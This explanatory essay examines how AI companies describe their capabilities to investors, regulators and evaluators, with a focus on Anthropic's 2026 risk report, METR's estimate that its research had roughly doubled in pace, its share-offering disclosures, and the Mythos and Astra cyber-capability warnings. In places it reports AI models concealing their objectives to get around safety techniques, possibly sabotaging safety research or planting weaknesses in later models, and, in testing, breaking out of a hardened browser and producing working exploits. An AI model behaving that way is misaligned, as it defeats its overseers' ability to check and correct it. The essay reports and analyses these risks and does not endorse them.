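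Prosecutors say Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. He may have sincerely expected the software to eventually do what he said it already did. That would explain why he thought he could get away with the claim, but the claim would still be inaccurate when he made it.

The SEC continues to bring such cases. In May 2026 it accused Nathan Fuller, a Texas man, of raising about $12.3 million from some 150 people, partly by promising that his own AI bots would trade crypto assets for them (SEC, 2026).

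All these companies and schemes were tiny compared with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the deceptions were unusually easy to explain to a judge. The cases show that the rewards for overstatement can outweigh the penalty, at least for a company that ends up too poor to fine. They are little evidence of how often overstatement happens, because regulators find out mainly about companies that fail or whose employees speak up.

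### What shareholders' lawsuits can measure

Shareholders bring more cases than regulators do. In a securities class action, they jointly sue a company for misleading them, usually after its share price has fallen. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15 AI-related cases in US federal courts in the first half of 2026. There were 16 in all of 2025, 15 in 2024 and seven in 2023.

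Some of these suits concern chips or data centres rather than inflated claims about what an AI product can do. Seven of the 15 cases from 2026 involved AI development. The consulting firm Secretariat separately counted 51 AI-related class actions over five years, according to Weiner, who says a significant majority alleged overstated or misrepresented capabilities.

Cornerstone measures losses by how much each company's market value fell at the end of the period that the lawsuit covers. By that measure, AI-related cases accounted for $385 billion in the first half of 2026, or 73% of the total, though they were only 13% of the cases. But a giant company can lose tens of billions of dollars in a day for reasons unrelated to deception, and anyone can file a lawsuit. The rise in filings may reflect more exaggeration, more AI companies, or lawyers who have noticed where the large losses are.

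Shares in the data engineering company Innodata fell 30% after a short seller accused it in early 2024 of exaggerating the role of AI in its business, according to Weiner. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) reports that shareholders then sued, alleging that Innodata had promoted its AI while cutting its research budget. The company replied that investors knew about its large overseas workforce and that "state-of-the-art" was ordinary sales talk. Short sellers make money when a share price falls, so the accuser had as much reason to exaggerate as Innodata did.

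### True numbers that mislead

Frontier developers have real models that anyone can try, so they don't need to pass off call-centre workers as AI, and an outright lie about a released model would be exposed within a week. Weiner observes that many disputes are now about whether the AI changes the economics of the business rather than whether it exists. A developer that wants to impress investors on that point can usually do so with a true number.

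Developers have plenty of choice in which benchmark scores they publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some large developers could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best result.

Such a result is biased upward even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and luck typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction. The highest of the ten scores will be, on average, about 15 points above the versions' true level. A rival that submits one version gets no such advantage. Trying many versions and releasing the best is ordinary engineering, and an honest team could publish the winning score without considering luck. Testing the winner again on fresh votes would remove the bias.

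Accurate benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to how well models do the work that customers will pay for. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. No model fully met the standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

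OpenAI could therefore tell investors that its model ties with Anthropic's, while Anthropic could tell them that its own is well ahead, and both would be quoting Epoch correctly. The hand-graded tasks don't settle which model is better either, since they come from a single employer, and a bank or a hospital might rank the models differently.

#### Three sizes for one company

Revenue also depends on definitions, though it sounds harder to distort than a benchmark score. In September 2026 many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), that this figure included the full value of sales made through partners. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and the cloud company keeps $30, OpenAI can record either $100 or $70 as revenue.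 When partner sales were not counted at full value, the annualised figure was about $50 billion. *Fortune*, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, gave roughly the same number at the end of November.

Quoting "annualised" revenue also makes a growing company look larger than its accounts do, because the figure is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion over the whole third quarter, a rate of $40 billion a year.

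In September, OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which is 20 times $70 billion, 28 times $50 billion or 35 times $40 billion. An investor who had seen only the $70 billion figure would have thought the shares much cheaper than one who had seen only the $40 billion figure.

The $70 billion has a good innocent explanation. Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, so anyone comparing the two companies has to count sales the same way for both. The number does harm when a news story reports it without the definition.

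### What happens when buyers can't see quality

Economists call a product a lemon if it has defects that the buyer can't see before paying. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people choose among AI systems when some are lemons. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems.

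Good systems were right 90% of the time, and lemons were right 15% of the time. All the good systems had high accuracy scores. So did a third of the lemons, but their training data was too poor for the scores to hold up in use. A high score was therefore much like a favourable benchmark result, which can be true even if the product is poor.

Some participants saw these scores, and others saw only the systems' names. Three, six or nine out of ten systems were lemons. The design implies the following chances of a right answer, compared with an assumed 55% for people who decide for themselves.

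| Lemons among the ten systems | Right answers when choosing blindly | Right answers when choosing a high scorer | High scorers that are lemons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 1 in 8 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 1 in 3 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 3 in 4 |

Participants who saw no scores misjudged how many of the AI systems were lemons. They overestimated the number when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and 30 rounds of practice barely helped. When there were nine, they kept using the AI systems far too often.

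Seeing the scores helped people a good deal in markets with fewer lemons. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, so a set of ten decisions could earn at most 300. The scores added about 36 coins per set when there were three lemons and 24 when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was only 8 coins, which could easily be chance. People who saw the scores didn't use AI significantly more often, but they picked better systems when they did.

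A separate group of 30 people faced nine low-quality systems and one good one, and were shown the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the good system every time. They earned 91 coins more per set than people who weren't shown this information. Yet they handed over only 58% of their decisions, and earned about a fifth less than they could have by always using the good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, liked being in control, or still distrusted AI.

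This market had no real sellers. Nobody could choose which score to publish, prices never changed, and a new set of systems appeared after every decision, so no seller could build a reputation. Participants had only pennies at stake and little experience of the tasks. Professional investors would probably do better, although Nate's investors did not.

The damage could be worse when prices are free to move. Erlei and colleagues describe the standard argument: buyers who can't tell good products from bad will pay only an average price, good sellers then leave because that price doesn't cover their costs, and average quality falls. Something similar could happen to start-ups seeking capital. Matthew Podolsky, the acting US attorney, said when prosecutors charged Nate's founder that this kind of deception takes money from legitimate start-ups and "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs".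 An honest founder with a working product would then have to give up more of the company to raise the same $10 million, or start exaggerating too.

### When the optimists are right

Much of what sounds like hype is sincere, and some of it has come true. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. A chief executive who told investors then that a model would score above 95% before the end of 2026 would have seemed to be exaggerating. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Weiner makes a similar point about the dot-com boom, which also produced some of the world's most influential companies.

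Nate's founder allegedly told investors in 2020 that his app was already using AI to shop on ordinary websites. AI agents can now do this, so even he would look far-sighted if he had only predicted it. A claim about the present can be checked against internal records from the time, but a forecast is harder to judge because an overoptimistic founder may believe it. Treating every bold forecast as shading the truth would also have meant dismissing some that proved accurate.

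Investors can end up backing inflated claims even when every founder is sincere. Suppose twenty founders honestly and independently estimate how well the same kind of product will work, and each is as likely to guess too high as too low. Investors back the five with the highest estimates. In more than 99 cases out of 100, all five will have guessed too high. Those five can then hire, give interviews and raise another round, while several founders with better judgement go unfunded.

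## What Anthropic told investors, the public and its evaluators in 2026

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic told the public, an outside evaluator and the buyers of its shares how much AI was speeding up its own research. Its descriptions differed mainly over whether the speed-up had reached a factor of 2, the point at which a threshold in its safety policy applies.

### Why a factor of 2 mattered

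Anthropic sets its capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold concerns AI that does AI research, which is feared because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each model helps build a better one until the models improve faster than people can check them.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions for crossing the threshold in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall abilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work. Second, AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than extra computing power or other inputs. The words "or expect" mean that Anthropic can cross the threshold on a forecast alone.

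Doubling the pace of progress would take a great deal of help from AI. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast for the total to double. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple formula that Cotra uses, the two matter equally and output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour.

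Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. She calls the figure very uncertain. If it is right, a company that has doubled its pace gets about nine-tenths of its effective research labour from AI.

### One August report, two versions

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, and that AI made its research significantly faster. Anthropic added that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2".

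Anthropic gave a longer, private version to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the private and public versions. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

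The public sentence was true if the private estimate was right, but few people who read "not yet" would have guessed how likely it was that the true figure was above 2. Suppose the estimate was 1.97 and errors of about 0.3 were typical. If the estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, there was a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic leaned towards thinking the estimate was too high, which might cut the chance to a third.

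There are good innocent explanations. The public sentence reported Anthropic's best guess, which was below 2. A figure of 1.97 drawn from a single indicator would have looked far more exact than it was. The company may also have thought that precise numbers would help its rivals. It didn't play everything down, either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an internal model, apparently stronger than any it sold, that it did not plan to release.

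If the wording was strategic, the share price would be an odd motive, because a company about to sell shares might well want investors to hear that its research has doubled in speed. Understatement would make more sense as a way to avoid announcing that the company had crossed its own safety threshold and facing any duties and awkward questions that followed.

Anthropic had also rewritten the threshold since its previous risk report, and it listed the change near the front of the new one. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that more detailed definitions had replaced the simpler ones. Changing a threshold shortly before assessing whether you have crossed it invites suspicion. But a detailed definition is also easier to enforce, and outsiders soon used the new one to argue that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

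In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research and had overlooked the acceleration that could come before full automation. The August report addressed acceleration directly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

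METR objected to how Anthropic had described its distance from the threshold. It did not claim that the July models had put the world in danger. But an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, and by METR's account this one may have come three months late.

### How METR reached "about twice"

METR's second document that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the months after the risk report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The staff worked from records and did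 not try the unreleased models.

The part that outsiders can follow uses an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of a score that Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, which equals about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

That estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

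Including unreleased models makes a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, without a lasting change of pace. He says Anthropic's system cards gave lower figures of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September and about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model. "At least 1.5" is compatible with the estimate of almost 2 that Anthropic had given METR in August, but it leaves a milder impression, though it may have been the honest result of a narrower measurement.

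Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They drew on evidence beyond the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of that evidence before publication.

In working out the cause of the acceleration, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said AI let people try many ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to program. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

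Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That seems likely, but the assessment alone doesn't establish it, because the threshold compares today's pace with the *fastest* sustained period before AI contributed much. METR used a nineteen-month baseline, which may include a slow period for Anthropic before late 2025. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% above that baseline, a measured ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

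Several other numbers were circulating at the same time and are easy to confuse. In *When AI builds itself*, public by June, Anthropic reported a count of lines of code but warned that it was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster Anthropic's staff felt the best internal model made them, in informal polls that METR treated as very loose evidence |
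| About 10 times | The research labour that Cotra thinks a doubled pace requires, compared with the old amount |
| 8 times | Lines of code per engineer per day at Anthropic |
| 1.9 times | The rise in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison with every developer's models included |

A company could truthfully have led with 12 to impress investors or with 1.4 to calm regulators. To its credit, Anthropic attached a caveat to the most flattering figure it made public.

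Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the scaling policy, replied to METR on X. According to Brinsa, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

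### From "may imminently" to "have met"

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26, three days before METR finished its research. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, reports that the filing is 338 pages long and lists nine risk factors about safety. Six of them concern AI itself, including the danger of recursive self-improvement.

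Recursive self-improvement is also central to Anthropic's business plan. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a blogger who has long warned about AI, describes a plan to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Six weeks earlier, by contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked AI developers in a public essay of September 12 to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

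The essay and the prospectus don't contradict each other, since Amodei was addressing the industry and a company can want industry-wide limits while keeping pace with its competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post for the general public, includes the same condition, as the company expected its figures to change if developers coordinated. But someone who had read only the essay would have expected Anthropic to slow down soon, while a fund manager who had read only the prospectus would have expected it to speed up.

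Some people also accused Anthropic of leaving its third-quarter results out of the October filing to hide them. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, too recently to prepare accounts careful enough for a prospectus. The results, published on November 2, were poor enough to make the suspicion understandable. *Fortune*, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), reported that quarter-over-quarter growth had fallen from about 144% to about 47%. But the delay is weak evidence of concealment, because it lasted only a week and ended well before anyone could buy the shares.

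In an amendment to its prospectus that week, Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR published its two documents on November 5. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings, so it must have seen them before then. It may have changed the prospectus because it knew they were coming. A company that learns something important during an offering is supposed to tell buyers, and Anthropic did so before the findings became public.

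On November 10 Anthropic filed a second amendment, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In it, Anthropic said it had now decided that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast its work was advancing overall, not on anything it had seen in its current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

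Relying on a forecast is convenient for Anthropic. If it had said that it could *observe* a doubling, people would have asked when the doubling began and whether "not yet" had been right in August. A forecast let it declare the threshold met without retracting the August statement. But a careful company might have chosen the same grounds. METR's observations were compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a tripling, and the policy allows Anthropic to act on a forecast so that it needn't wait for such arguments to end.

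Knowing what Anthropic expected in August would help to settle this. Thinking that a doubling is plausible is weaker than expecting one. But the company knew that progress was speeding up, and the blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that the August report showed the models' abilities growing faster than a straight line. If the pace was already 1.97 times the old rate and still rising, a doubling could not have been far off. According to Mowshowitz, the material Anthropic showed METR included forecasts for a future model. A forecast from July or early August that put the pace above twice the old rate would suggest that the public claim was shaded, while one that first crossed that level in October would support Anthropic's account.

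### Why the share price can't settle it

Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17 and set the price the next day at $83 a share, above the range of $70 to $78 it had given buyers. On 980 million shares, the $5 above the top of the range came to about $4.9 billion. The higher price does not establish that investors were unconcerned by the news about the threshold, or that they liked it.

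The price doesn't show how investors reacted to the news. Measuring that requires a price from just before the news and another from just after, as in the study of dot-com name changes. Anthropic's shares had never traded on an exchange, so there was no price from November 9 to compare. The range was an opening position in a negotiation between the company, its banks and their clients. Banks often start low, and an offering can end above its range simply because the banks underestimated demand for a famous company.

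The news also arrived in stages. Investors had read "may imminently meet" a week earlier and METR's estimate five days earlier, and they were weighing the third-quarter results during the same fortnight. The statement could also push the value both up and down, because a doubled pace of research makes better products more likely, but also accidents and regulation. A buyer who thought these effects cancelled out would have paid the same as one who never read the amendment.

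Prediction markets are a rough substitute for a share price. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic fell by about 4% in these markets when news of its third-quarter revenue came out. A similar figure for November 10 would be useful, but prediction markets are often small, and a few enthusiasts can move their prices.

### Ninety-four pages of warnings

The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 fill about 94 pages and some 69,800 words. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the passages about AI at the greatest length. Anthropic writes that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share this concern. It warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

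Anthropic warns that, because Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. The company says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

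Anthropic's staff have been blunter in public. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, gave a personal estimate above 10% within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month with a warning about extinction.

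"Could pose" is compatible with a probability of one in four or one in a million. An investor who knew only that phrase would not have guessed that Amodei, who signed the prospectus, thought the chance was at least one in ten. But the prospectus is a company statement, and a company whose staff disagree about the odds has no single number to give. Amodei's estimate also covers everyone's AI, not just Anthropic's.

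Extinction is an odd risk to disclose to shareholders because it would wipe out every other investment along with Anthropic's shares. Someone choosing between Anthropic's shares and another company's can therefore almost ignore it, however much it matters to them as a human being. A smaller catastrophe that bankrupted Anthropic but spared other companies would matter far more to that choice. This gives Anthropic's lawyers a sound reason to write briefly about extinction and at length about accidents and lawsuits.

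#### Candour, boilerplate or understatement

Nolan calls the document "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company trying to go public. It tells buyers that the industry's product might end humanity, and it is hard to think of another company that has done so. Anthropic had been giving similar warnings for years, so it didn't invent them for the offering. Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic, credited Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming things in the August risk report.

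The warnings may also be there as legal protection, and their 94 pages cover most possible accidents. The general passages about misuse and power-hungry governments could appear in any AI company's prospectus. But the passage on safety research is not typical boilerplate, because it concerns something happening inside Anthropic. The amendment of November 10 is even less generic, because in it the company changed a warning that something might happen into a statement that it had. Legal caution could still explain the change, since investors can sue a company for warning that something might happen when it knows it already has.

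Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He says that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats aligning its models as mostly routine engineering, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. The comparison with Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates supports his complaint about emphasis. But Mowshowitz thinks that runaway self-improvement would probably kill everyone, and hardly any prospectus that a bank would agree to use could satisfy someone who believes that. He judged the text against what he thinks is true, while Nolan compared the same pages with other companies' prospectuses.

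Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business scholar at Tufts University, complains instead that Anthropic is silent about harm to people who don't own its shares. That is an overstatement, since Nolan quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that "harm society". But largely because the passage is in a list of risk factors, it presents such harm as a threat to the investment, much as an oil company might list a spill among its legal costs.

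The objection has more force against Anthropic than it would against most companies because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. It tells investors this on the first pages of the prospectus. Its risk reports are the closest thing it publishes to a list of risk factors for everyone else, and in August it gave those readers the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2".

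## When a warning about danger also advertises the product

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Critics accuse AI companies of using such warnings as free advertising, since newspapers report frightening claims without charging. Critics also accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which means getting the rules meant to restrain them written in their own favour. If frightened legislators required every developer to spend $10 million on safety testing, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily afford it, while a start-up with $20 million might have to close.

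Both charges can be true of an accurate warning. To show that a developer slanted its warning, critics must also show that it made the danger sound greater than it believed it was.

### From GPT-2 to regulatory capture

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and held back the full version for fear that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released progressively larger versions and then the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and people who think AI companies raise false alarms still cite it. But when OpenAI announced the model, it was a nonprofit with no product to sell, and nobody had much experience of how people would use such a model.

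The historian of technology Lee Vinsel complained in a 2021 essay about criticism that feeds hype. He mainly meant academics and journalists who accept a company's boasts and then describe the terrible things that would follow if the boasts were true. For example, a critic who warns that an app can control people's minds is also telling advertisers that the app is effective.

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of scaring people to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had already suggested that Amodei wanted AI to be so frightening that only Anthropic would be trusted to build it. Amodei vehemently denied this in a podcast interview (Fortune, 2025). Huang sells chips to nearly every AI developer, so he had his own reasons to dislike talk of restrictions.

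### The model that Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

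Project Glasswing gave the model to large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Once the free credits ran out, the published price was $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Based on figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), that is five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released to everyone in May.

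Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticizing the restriction as "clearly incredible marketing" and comparing it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million. Anthropic was giving away $100 million of use rather than charging for it, but a free trial is also a way to sell a product, and the price list was already public. Altman had a competing product and argued for it on the grounds that people should have broad access to powerful AI.

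People with less at stake disagreed among themselves. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the announcement's claims at some length in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) and wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me." *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won't 'Reshape Cybersecurity'*, in the trade magazine CRN, calls Mythos a huge deal for how companies handle software flaws but rejects the broader claim that it will reshape cybersecurity, which came from the second sentence of Anthropic's post.

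Warnings from central bankers gave the model publicity that no advertising budget could buy. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) recounts that the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest US banks about the model, and that the Governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

### What outsiders found when they tested it

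Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, states that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

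Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the test did not penalize Mythos Preview for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. A month later, a newer version completed the first simulation six times out of ten and the second three times (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

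US government testers also found Mythos Preview to be well ahead of other models. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn known flaws into working attacks, Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. In an academic test with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

These results rule out the crudest form of the accusation, that Mythos was an ordinary model made to sound dangerous. It is less clear how much the restriction protected anyone. In late April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with limits on risky uses, and it produced about three-quarters as many exploits as Mythos in the academic test. Anthropic had predicted that such abilities would soon spread. If they spread within weeks, withholding a single model can't have given defenders much time.

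#### What the companies did with it

Mosk mainly studies what happened to the software of the companies that had access to Mythos. He compares 13 of them with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms had barred from its models before Mythos existed. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 a month for each firm. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws that people reported to them.

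Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so the extra disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk found no sign of this. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly published flaws from these firms within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in either direction, but it does rule out a doubling. Attackers may also never have bothered with most of the flaws Mythos found.

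The comparison has obvious weaknesses, since China has its own disclosure rules and Anthropic chose the firms rather than selecting them at random. Still, it is good evidence that Anthropic had described a real ability. It doesn't show what criminals would have done with the model, because they never had it. A warning that works removes some of the evidence that it was needed, which makes it harder for honest developers to justify their warnings and helps any that exaggerate.

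### OpenAI's turn

Four months after Altman's joke about the bomb shelter, OpenAI issued a similar warning. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in its coming model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. By then OpenAI, like Anthropic, was preparing to list its shares.

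OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. Under OpenAI's policy, a model crosses it if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it.

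OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks. On September 1, it announced that Astra was the first model to reach its highest danger level. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra broadly and called it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Only a small group of testers could use its full hacking abilities.

A cynic would point out that the threshold announcement also advertised the launch. OpenAI could reply that it published the first warning within a day of reaching its conclusion, nearly four weeks before the release, and that customers deserved notice that the safeguards might interrupt their work. The release also fit what Altman had argued in April, since OpenAI sold the model to everyone and restricted only the dangerous part.

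### What announcements did to other companies' shares

Nobody would gain much by frightening investors if investors ignored what AI companies say. In early 2026 investors clearly paid attention, though it is much harder to say how much any one announcement moved prices.

The best-known share-price falls began on February 3, after Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork assistant do legal, financial and other office work. Selling started with legal and data companies and then spread, according to Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026). ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reports that Thomson Reuters fell 18% that day and that the software and services companies in the S&P 500 lost $830 billion of market value over six straight days of losses. A fund that tracks the sector fell 12% over four sessions, then rebounded that Friday (Advisor Perspectives,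 2026).

Later that month, IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000 after Anthropic promoted Claude as a way to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that much banking software uses. On February 24, Anthropic announced partnerships with several software companies, and their shares helped lead the sector back up (Reuters, *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally*, 2026). But shares in partners such as Thomson Reuters and Salesforce were still far down for the year, according to Fintool (2026).

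None of these announcements was a warning. Anthropic was advertising ordinary office products, and investors worked out for themselves who might suffer.

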